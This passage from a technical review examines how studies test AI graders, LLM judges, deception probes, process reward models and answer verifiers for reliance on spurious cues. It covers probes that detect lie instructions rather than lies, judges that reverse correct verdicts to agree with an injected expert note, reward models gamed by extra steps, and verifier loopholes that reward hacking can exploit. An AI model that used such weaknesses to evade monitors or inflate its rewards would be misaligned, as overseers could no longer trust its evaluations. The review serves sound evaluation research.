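Probes trained on the models' activations have a similar problem. Sun and colleagues trained them on sound solutions the model accepted and flawed ones it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, accuracy was 89% on new cases of this kind but below 50% on flawed solutions the model had accepted. They conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of validity. But the model's verdict matched the true label in every training case, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict, which would also make it fail on flawed solutions the model accepts.

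### Whether the flaws are really flaws

Whether a shuffled solution is invalid depends on what a grader is supposed to assess. Sun and colleagues define a step as invalid if it follows from neither the question nor the previous steps, and by that definition shuffling makes a solution invalid. But one of their examples, about a man watching a 52-hour show, contains only true equations. It uses the total for the first three days before calculating it, and a reader could put the steps back in order without adding anything. GPT-5.4 called the scrambled order "not ideal" but gave the solution full marks.

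In the main experiment, accepting a shuffled solution was a grading mistake, because the instructions included a shuffled solution marked 1 out of 3. The experiments on the models' activations used a shorter prompt that told models to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises but didn't mention order, so accepting a shuffled solution is much easier to defend in those experiments. For GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on all the groups classified 84% of the shuffled solutions correctly, while the model itself rejected only 22.8%. Its activations apparently contained information about the order that its verdicts didn't reflect.

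Even when a solution's reasoning is circular, how to grade it can be debatable. One problem concerns a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer, 20 trucks, with invented principles, but it also states that 20 plus its double makes 60. GPT-6 Astra accepted this as equivalent to t + 2t = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count that verdict as a forced rationalisation because the solution never derives the answer. However, the solution does check the answer correctly, and some teachers would accept that.

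Missing steps make the same problem worse, because people didn't reliably see them as flaws. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 Americans with at least a high school education to solve three problems and grade nine solutions each. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. They correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of those with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers but flawed reasoning. On solutions with missing steps, their grading was close to chance, which is 50% for a choice between full marks and anything less. If the four flaws were equally common in the study, people must have averaged about 83% on the other three, the same as on sound solutions. Missing steps would then account for almost all of the small gap between their accuracy on flawed reasoning and on sound solutions.

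One explanation is that a right answer misleads people too. Another is that readers don't count a gap as an error when they can fill it in themselves. In one example, a cyclist stops after 20 miles of a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, omitting only the step 40 − 15 = 25. People often skip steps this small when writing mathematics. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, so a model's low score on missing steps is poor evidence that it relies on the answer.

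Process reward models provide some evidence for the second explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a later answer can't influence the score. The model still detected only 49% of the missing steps, compared with 91% of the circular solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the answer could have influenced such models during training, through labels based on whether continuations reach it.

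These disputes affect the size of the result. GPT-oss-20B's simple average is 56% across the four flaws, but 81% across circular reasoning and missing premises alone. For Qwen3-235B, the figures are 65% and 87%. The comparison with people is also less direct than it appears, because people graded only school-level problems, while more than half of the solutions the models graded were based on competition problems, which the models found harder.

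### Changing the steps and keeping the final reply

Agent runs make it easier to plant a fault that is indisputably a fault, because a program can define the correct procedure. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order and the returns policy, and check eligibility before issuing a refund. A script produced correct runs, and another program planted one fault at a time and replayed the run. Four types of fault, such as refunding the right amount without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

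This is a sensitivity test with the ending held fixed. A judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply gets the same input for the faulty run and its clean original, so it can't detect the fault. A judge of this kind, based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the clean originals exactly as often.

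Detection rates appeared to differ between fault types because of where Mohammadi's program had planted the faults. The judge flagged most replies that confirmed a full refund, including 13 of 17 clean ones, but none of the 50 clean replies in three of the scenarios where the agent should refuse a refund and refer the case to a person. Faults that could occur only in refund cases therefore seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the same model, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the judge still could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Reporting only the share of faults detected would have implied an ability that the judge could not have had.

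The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs when it could see every step and was told to check each one. Mohammadi varied the extra text and the instructions separately to find out which made the difference. The table shows the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of clean originals flagged, for the faults that left the reply unchanged.

| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
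|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the judge to assess the final reply made it miss some faults in the earlier steps, even though it was given every step. It still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An auditor who finds that a judge neglects the steps should therefore check the prompt before concluding that the model is at fault.

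The judge checked the agent's steps but often missed invented claims in the final reply. In one fault type, the agent followed the procedure correctly but ended with such a claim, for example that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The fault here is in the final reply, so the judge has to assess the reply as part of the content. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

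Planted faults can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14B judge model also act as the agent for 60 episodes, and a rule checker flagged 13, all for stopping too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with replies that made the case sound resolved. This is consistent with reliance on a confident ending, but the sample is very small, and the same model was both agent and judge.

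Larger paired tests also show that giving a judge the whole run isn't always enough. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs by a personal-assistant agent. The faults included false claims of success and conflicts between the agent's log and the final state of its files. Their system, Sauron, can use a claim to reach a verdict only after a separate check against the original source. It detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Rival judges did worse, even with access to the full log. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from reliance on the agent's closing report.

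### Rerunning events in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can change an outcome by changing its cause, which keeps the rest of the run consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, did this with MiniGrid, a set of simple games in which an agent moves around a grid, opens doors and collects objects. Vision-language models acted as judges, using images of the run to decide whether the agent had succeeded. For each successful run, the team made a small change to the game and replayed the same actions, which now led to failure. The simulator confirmed both outcomes.

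This tests whether a judge responds to what happened, since the actions alone can't distinguish the two runs. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the success and rejects the failure. Guessing earns at most 25%. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32.2% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%. In another of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled almost everything a failure. It accepted only 6% of successful runs, but its verdicts were therefore perfectly consistent when the team rearranged the images.

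Many of these errors come from misreading the images. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's score rose from 46.9% to 76.5% when the team replaced the images with exact descriptions of the game's state. A judge's failure to respond to a changed outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge ignores the outcome.

Another version of each run hides selected early evidence but preserves the success. The correct label stays the same, as in an invariance test, but a judge may have good reason to become less confident. An unchanged verdict could mean that the judge didn't use the early evidence, or that the rest of the run was enough to establish success. The edit would be more informative for a question that can't be answered from the ending, such as whether the agent took a forbidden route.

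The replayed failures could also provide an invariance test for judges that assess an agent's decisions. If something the agent didn't know about changes the outcome, the quality of its decisions stays the same, and so should the score. The change would have to stay hidden from the agent until after its last action. Otherwise, repeating the original actions would mean ignoring new information, which would make the decisions worse.

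### What a score adds once the outcome is known

Developers usually know whether a run passed its tests before they ask a judge to assess it, so a process score that mostly repeats this outcome adds little, even if it predicts quality well. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score improves predictions for someone who already knows the run's outcome and cost.

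The researchers gave agents 158 tasks from seven Python projects. Each agent had to write a test that exposed a known bug, and the visible outcome was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code. A test can fail for the wrong reason, so the researchers also used a hidden standard. The test had to pass once the bug was fixed, pass again on a second run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, but only 208 met the hidden standard.

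Language-model judges then scored each run without access to the hidden results. Four judges, based on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, added no clear predictive value beyond the outcome and cost. A 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-32B, raised the AUC by 0.050, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.095. Most of that gain came from information a developer could get by counting. After the researchers added eight simple measures, such as how many files the agent read and whether it ran its own test, the judge's contribution fell to 0.020, and the interval just included zero.

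In another comparison, the researchers told the 32B judge the visible outcome of each run.

| Judge's information | AUC of its score alone | AUC added to outcome and cost |
|---|---|---|
| The run only | 0.728 | 0.050 |
| The run and its visible outcome | 0.831 | 0.056 |

Seeing the outcome made the judge look much better at assessing runs, but almost all of the improvement came from information the developer already had. Using the outcome was reasonable, since a test that doesn't fail on the faulty code can't meet the hidden standard. But anyone comparing the two judges by AUC alone would greatly overestimate what the judge that saw the outcome adds.

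Disclosing the outcome works like a cue edit, because it adds a statement about how the run turned out and leaves the run itself unchanged. But the researchers disclosed only true outcomes, while an invariance test would also disclose false ones and measure how far they move the score. Even without the disclosure, the judge wasn't fully blind to the outcome, because agents could run their draft tests and the results appeared in the log. Removing all such outputs made no clear difference to the 32B judge's AUC, but the agent's own account of the results remained.

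Comparing only runs with the same visible outcome removes the outcome's effect on the score more directly. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, 42.0% of those with above-median scores met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Across all 722 tests, the score added 0.103 to the AUC from cost alone, with an interval of 0.022 to 0.209. The score therefore reflected something about the quality of a run that the outcome didn't show. How widely this applies is uncertain, because 91% of the tests that met the standard came from two of the seven projects, and the study included no judge larger than 32 billion parameters.

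## Testing lie detectors, automated judges and reward models

A classifier can also rely on cues unrelated to the ending. A lie detector may respond to a model's instructions or writing style, a judge to a label about who wrote an answer, and a reward model to bullet points. Testers edit these cues in the same way, but they often can't be as sure that the edit leaves the correct score unchanged.

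### Probes and the instruction to lie

A deception probe scores a language model's internal activations for signs that the model is being deceptive. Developers need examples of honesty and deception to train one, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model which to produce. In one common method, the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the instruction.

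Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on the model Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instructions, the facts, the network layer and which words they averaged over. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the instructions would matter just as much if the probes were recognising the instructions themselves.

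A better test uses conflict examples in which a model was told to lie but answered truthfully. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) put 1,000 factual questions to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, instructing them to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.998, but in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. On the 27B model, the AUC was 0.998 for questions where the attempted lie failed and 1.000 for those where it succeeded.

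These probes fail as detectors of false answers because they can't distinguish a lie from a correct answer given under orders to lie. They might still be right about intent, if the model was in some sense trying to lie. Kumar considers both readings and thinks the identical scores make it more likely that the probes simply recognise the prompt.

Probes of this kind do much worse when the pressure to lie is less explicit. The standard probe in the study by Natarajan and colleagues had an AUC of 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie. On one part of MASK, a benchmark of situations that give a model a reason to lie, the probe's AUC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to leave out damaging information. The probe flagged its truthful answer to a question about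 the 737 MAX as deceptive.

Neither study tests spontaneous deception. The MASK prompts were also written to elicit lies, so the comparison is between ordering a model to lie and strongly hinting that it should. Kumar planned a dataset of models deliberately underperforming on tests, but dropped it because the models rarely complied.

Matching the training instructions to the type of deception helps somewhat. With instructions about lying under pressure, the AUC on the same part of MASK rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but only when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance on separate data averaged 0.721.

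### Changes of style

Kumar also tested whether the probes still worked when the models answered in eight styles, including pirate, robotic and sarcastic. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. Probes trained on plain answers had an average AUC of 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485, roughly chance, on the 27B model. The larger models follow style instructions more closely, which may be why their probes' performance fell more. The test isn't strictly paired, because the models wrote new answers in each style and could have lied differently, or less often, in some styles.

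The new probe for the 27B model, trained with four of the styles added to its data, had an average AUC of 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the weakness came entirely from narrow training data. But this second experiment also used a different layer of the network, and most of the improvement came with that change.

| Probe for the 27B model | Average AUC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
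| Layer 27, trained on plain answers | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, trained on plain answers | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, trained on plain answers and four other styles | 0.983 |

Varied training data therefore added 0.062, a useful gain, but much smaller than the headline comparison implies. The labels still matched the instructions, so the improved probe may just be better at recognising an instruction to lie in any style.

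### Role-play

Role-play lets a tester hold the instruction fixed and change the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

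In this form, the data have the same flaw as the training recipe, because a probe can tell which answers are false from the system prompt alone. So the team also placed both answers after the character's prompt. A probe that detects false statements should still separate the two answers, but one that relies on the prompt can't.

They also built three sets of conflict examples. In the first, the question might be "What is 7+6?", with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. In the second set, the truth conflicts with what the model is likely to say, and in the third, with what a character privately believes. The table shows AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the probe consistently ranks the false answer as more truthful.

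| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a conversation | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
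| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes depended heavily on the prompt. The third was trained on data in which the prompt was useless as a cue, and it passed the role-play test. But it did worst of all when truth conflicted with obedience, so removing one cue from the training data had left another. The last row shows the team's own probe.

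Whether the role-play test preserves the correct label depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's answer in its default role, because a falsehood can mislead users whatever the reason for it. By that definition, the character the model plays shouldn't affect the label. But a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and Natarajan and colleagues consider it a fault when a probe flags harmless fiction. A probe could therefore fail one team's test by doing what the other team wants. The square-bracket test avoids most of this dispute, since 11 is the wrong answer to 7 + 6 in any role.

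### Why a good signal doesn't keep a probe honest

A probe may use a cue even when the content is strong and learnable. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022; a different Kumar) proves this for a linear classifier that maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest training examples. In the paper's setting, the activations divide cleanly into features that a concept causes and other features, and the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. The probe will still give the other features some weight if they also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

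A small example shows why. Suppose one feature measures falsehood and another measures whether the model received an instruction to lie. The training data contain these four points:

| Example | Falsehood | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | 1 | 1 | lie |
| Blatant lie without an instruction | 3 | −1 | lie |
| Ordinary honest answer | −1 | −1 | honest |
| Plainly honest answer despite an instruction | −3 | 1 | honest |

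The falsehood feature alone separates them perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally also separates them perfectly and increases the margin to √2, or about 1.41, the largest possible, so the probe will use both. For a subtle lie told without an instruction, at (0.5, −1), the sum is negative and the probe classifies the lie as honest, although the falsehood feature alone would have classified it correctly.

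Most deception probes use logistic regression, which approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights. Real activations aren't so cleanly separable, and developers usually apply such a penalty. But the theorem still shows that perfect accuracy doesn't imply that a probe uses only the intended concept, even if that concept is clearly represented.

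The obvious remedy is to add training examples that make the cue unhelpful near the boundary. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, each paired with a true and a false answer. They labelled the answers by truth, so the answer that obeyed the instruction was labelled false. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the training data contained similar conflicts. On the role-play test, the probe's AUC stayed above 0.900 on all three models, which is stronger evidence because the training data contained no characters.

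A classifier that passes several such tests may still rely on other spurious cues. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three sets of conflict examples, but its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

A detector's training data also need to resemble the answers it will judge. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which responses needed expensive review, in models with up to 405 billion parameters. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, probes trained and used on the same dataset flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses in all models above 1 billion parameters. When the probes were trained on MASK instead, the rate exceeded 30% for the Qwen models. Similarly, a probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained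 on other models' responses flagged more than half of the Llama model's own truthful responses at the strictest thresholds.

### Labels about the source of an answer

Judges are easier to test than probes, because a tester can add a sentence to the prompt and leave the answers unchanged. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They gave each response a label, such as "written by a human author" or "written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the two labels and ran the judge again.

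| Judge and material | Labels | Chose first response | Chose it after the swap | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini, explanations | 2025 / 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o, explanations | expert / unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
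| Gemini, stories | human / language model | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

Marioriyad and colleagues define the "verdict shift rate" in the last column as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they calculate a net difference. The true flip rate for GPT-4o in the first row is therefore at least 30%.

The study also reports that judges prefer experts to other people, people to language models, and language models to unknown sources. The evidence for the last preference is weak because it rests on shifts of 4 or 5 points, which in 100 pairs are not statistically significant if even one verdict flipped the other way. However, all four results point in the same direction.

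The judges had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label, so reading their reasons would not have revealed the effect. However, the required format had them choose before explaining, and reasoning written before the choice might have revealed more.

Some of these labels are arguably relevant. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert's explanation is more likely to be correct, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to consider the date and the author. The largest shift, 30 points, was on explanations, where a date is most informative. The results for stories are better evidence of a fault, because a story's date or author is a poor guide to its quality. A judge needs explicit instructions if it is meant to ignore such information, and the prompt for the explanations listed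 only correctness and clarity as criteria.

### An earlier opinion

A judge that can check the facts has much less reason to rely on a spurious cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to verify an agent's work. The cue was a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident conclusion. That conclusion always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. Four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, assessed runs from five datasets.

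Each judge evaluated every run three times without the note and three times with it, and the majority verdict in each set counted. When a judge's verdict was correct without the note, adding the note made it wrong up to 40% of the time. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. Even a casual remark from someone who claimed to have only skimmed the run reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

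Some flips would have happened without the note. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a difficult run, a majority of three verdicts is right 89.6% of the time, so about 10% of correct majorities would become wrong on a repeat. This noise can't plausibly explain a flip rate of 40%, but it could account for much of a rate near 10%.

A second experiment had a more suitable control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which types of error they contained. Adding a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as adding irrelevant text of the same length. Notes that asserted an error had a much larger effect, especially when they were worded confidently and attributed to an expert. The judge was therefore responding to the claim rather than to the presence of extra text.

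Brown and colleagues used a panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the judges' errors. In 75% of the harmful flips by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated properly, stated the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. A person reading the full trace could have noticed this reversal, unlike the unstated preference for newer answers. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. The Claude judges also flipped more often when they took more steps, but harder runs probably need more steps and are easier to misjudge, so checking may not have made the judges more suggestible.

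The notes sometimes helped, because they always contradicted the judge and so were correct whenever it was wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, the note reversed 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones. At these rates, the note lowers overall accuracy only if the judge was initially right more than 62.5% of the time. A one-line warning against deferring to earlier reviews cut reversals of correct verdicts from 18% to 5%, but it also cut reversals of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%.

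This raises the same difficulty as the expert label. An honest expert's opinion is evidence, so a judge shouldn't always ignore it. But in many of these runs, the judge could check the answer directly. Once it has counted the 200 rows, the expert's opinion adds almost nothing and shouldn't change the verdict. About a third of the helpful flips involved a better investigation, which suggests that a judge can reasonably let such notes influence what it checks, but not decide the verdict.

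### Format and the Evaluator Stress Test

Models trained against a fixed judge can learn to please it with headings and bullet points instead of better answers. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) describe in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tries to detect this during training. It makes five copies of a response with different formatting and five with different content, then measures how much the judge's score falls on average in each group. If the falls are F for format and C for content, the test calculates

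G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It flags the response if G exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. One of the paper's examples is a clear, accurate summary with F = 0.08 and C = 0.15. This gives G = 0.35, so the test passes it.

The format edits are a sensible invariance test. Programs checked that each edited copy kept the original meaning, and people agreed for 87% of the copies in a sample. False alarms rose from 6.2% to 18.3% when edits failed the automatic checks, which is direct evidence that faulty edits distort the test's results.

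The content edits are less convincing. They are supposed to change the quality of the content, but the team made them by paraphrasing the response or extracting its key points, and required the edited versions to keep the meaning too. A faithful paraphrase should barely change a good judge's output, so C is close to zero for the best judges, and G can be large even when F is tiny. For example, with F = 0.02 and C = 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test raises an alarm.

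The formula also breaks down when C is negative, which means the judge rates the altered content higher. The paper's example of a badly gamed response has F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, which gives G = 1.63, outside the intended range of 0 to 1. If C fell further, to −0.40, G would be about −3.4 and the response would pass the test. Reporting F and C separately would avoid this problem. Deleting or falsifying a key point would also be a better test of sensitivity.

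The complete system also tracks whether the judge still agrees with people and whether the reasoning is valid. Akter and colleagues tested it against human labels on 1,200 responses. They report 74.2% precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and 78.6% recall (the share of gamed responses that it caught), but these figures are for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere, the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which is close to the average of the eight. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score only from 0.734 to 0.694, so most of the performance came from the other components.

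The test can detect only the kind of gaming that its edits undo. It caught only 11% to 18% of responses that gained high scores through confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, because changing the format left those tricks intact.

### Extra steps, new orders and confident words

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to process reward models. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning in three ways. They inserted steps that repeated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The edits were meant to leave the correctness of each solution unchanged.

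They measured how much the correlation between a model's scores and correctness fell, and the share of chains whose score rose by more than 10%. Each cell below lists these two figures in that order.

| Process reward model | Original correlation | Extra steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
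| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

Confident phrases had little effect on correlation, and each of the first four models was most sensitive to either extra steps or reordering. RLHFlow's scores hardly tracked correctness even before the changes, which may explain why it seems robust. For Math-Shepherd, inserting neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, so added text alone does not explain the larger falls.

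The 10% threshold is relative, so low scores need a smaller absolute rise to count as inflated. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, but a larger rise from 0.90 to 0.98 doesn't. This helps explain how Math-Shepherd's average score could fall slightly after the extra steps even though 22.4% of its scores rose by more than 10%.

Extra steps can raise a score through arithmetic alone. If a solution's score is the average r of its k steps, and an editor inserts m steps with an average score of r′, the total changes by

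m(r′ − r) / (k + m).

A solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.6. Adding four harmless restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75, an increase of 25%. Every step score may be correct, so the fault is in the averaging. The minimum step score would stay at 0.3, and the product of the scores would fall. The test therefore evaluates the scoring rule as well as the model, and developers who use the minimum may not have this problem.

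Reordering is harder to interpret. In their study of conflict examples, Sun and colleagues treat shuffled steps as a flaw that graders should catch, while Shihab and colleagues treat reordering as an edit that graders should ignore. The two can be compatible, because the program Shihab and colleagues used was meant to keep each step after the ones it depends on. But it didn't always succeed, and human reviewers who checked a sample of edited chains judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid.

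The researchers say they removed the invalid chains, but only 313 of the original 5,000 are missing from the final set, some because a program couldn't read them. If 11.3% of all the reordered chains were invalid, that would be about 565, so at least 250 invalid chains probably remained. A good process reward model should give those chains lower scores.

The correctness labels depend only on whether the final answer is right, so a chain with a right answer would keep its "correct" label even if reordering had ruined the argument. Half of the chains contained a deliberately inserted error that made the answer wrong, so the correctness of the answer mostly matched that of the steps. Even so, these labels suit an outcome reward model better than a model that is supposed to evaluate steps.

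The paper's explanation for the reordering result also doesn't fit its own data. Shihab and colleagues prove that random noise unrelated to correctness would weaken the correlation, and they say this happened to Math-Shepherd. But they also report that reordering raised the scores of incorrect chains while the scores of correct ones stayed about the same. That change is related to correctness, so the theorem doesn't apply. It is also more worrying than random noise, because reordering specifically makes bad solutions look better.

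### Answer checkers and guaranteed equivalence

The cleanest edits are those for mathematical answers, where the content is the answer itself and the cue is how it is written. Many developers train models with rewards from a verifier, a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to four widely used verifiers by rewriting answers in forms that are equivalent by construction, such as "12" with a full stop added. Any rejection is therefore an error, and nobody has to inspect the edit.

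Verifiers differed widely across 307,420 verdicts. When the reference answers themselves were submitted, verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. For the default configuration that reads LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors on forms it was meant to handle. The main cause was a trailing full stop or line break, so a developer could probably fix most of these errors with a few lines of code.

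A rewrite can preserve an answer's mathematical meaning and still make the answer wrong. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 2/4 is wrong even though it equals 1/2. A tester has to exclude rewrites that break an explicit request about form.

A verifier that accepted everything would pass all of these tests, so the audit also needs wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a numerical checker that never accepted off-by-one answers when the numbers were below 10,000 and always accepted them from 10,000 upwards, because its tolerance grew in proportion to the number. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this pattern, since it allows an error of 1 at 10,000 but only 0.9999 at 9,999. In a counting question, 10,001 is wrong if the correct answer is 10,000.

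Wrongly accepted answers matter most during training, because a model can learn to produce more of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect them. The verifier gives a wrong answer that it accepts the same reward as a right one, so rewards can rise while correctness falls. The paper proposes a correction that uses separate audits of whether answers are correct. In experiments that included a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

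## Whether passing the test predicts performance on new data

An invariance test result matters more for new data when the cue and the content disagree more often in that data. A grader that reads only the final answer fails the test on any set of problems. On school arithmetic, where the answer and the steps rarely disagree, it would still be more accurate than most graders that read the steps. On Olympiad problems, where they often disagree, it would be less accurate than a good grader that reads the steps.

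### When ignoring the cue helps

The theoretical case for ignoring cues is that a predictor that uses only the label's causes has the lowest possible worst-case error when the process that produces the label stays the same but everything else can change by any amount. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether using only causes helps in practice, using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, and they kept some data from other domains for testing. They used published research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these were 4 of the 25 features: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. High blood pressure did not qualify, because diabetes can cause it.

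In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causes of the outcome, in familiar domains and in new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure, improved accuracy in new domains.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem, which assumes that the data include all of the label's direct causes. Their simulations suggest that causal features predict better only when the change between domains is large. Graders of reasoning may meet both conditions better than medical tables do. A health survey omits many causes of diabetes, so blood pressure adds information about the missing ones, but a written solution contains all its steps. The share of conflict examples can also change a lot between problem sets. These results are therefore strong evidence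 against expecting invariance to improve accuracy in general, but weaker evidence against requiring it of graders.

A cue with an unstable link to the label can still help a classifier that adapts. The main example in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) is classifying digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The labels contain deliberate errors, so shape predicts them 75% of the time in every dataset. Colour predicts them better in training, but its link to the label varies between datasets.

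Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time in a new dataset. If colour and shape err independently, colour will agree with the shape-based prediction 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. A developer can measure this agreement without any labels, calculate the 90% from it and start using colour. If the agreement were 30%, colour would match the label only 10% of the time, and a classifier that predicted the opposite label from colour would also be right 90% of the time.

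This works only if the cue and the content are independent among examples with the same label. Worked solutions probably don't meet that condition, because the errors that leave the final answer correct may also be the ones missed when reading the steps.

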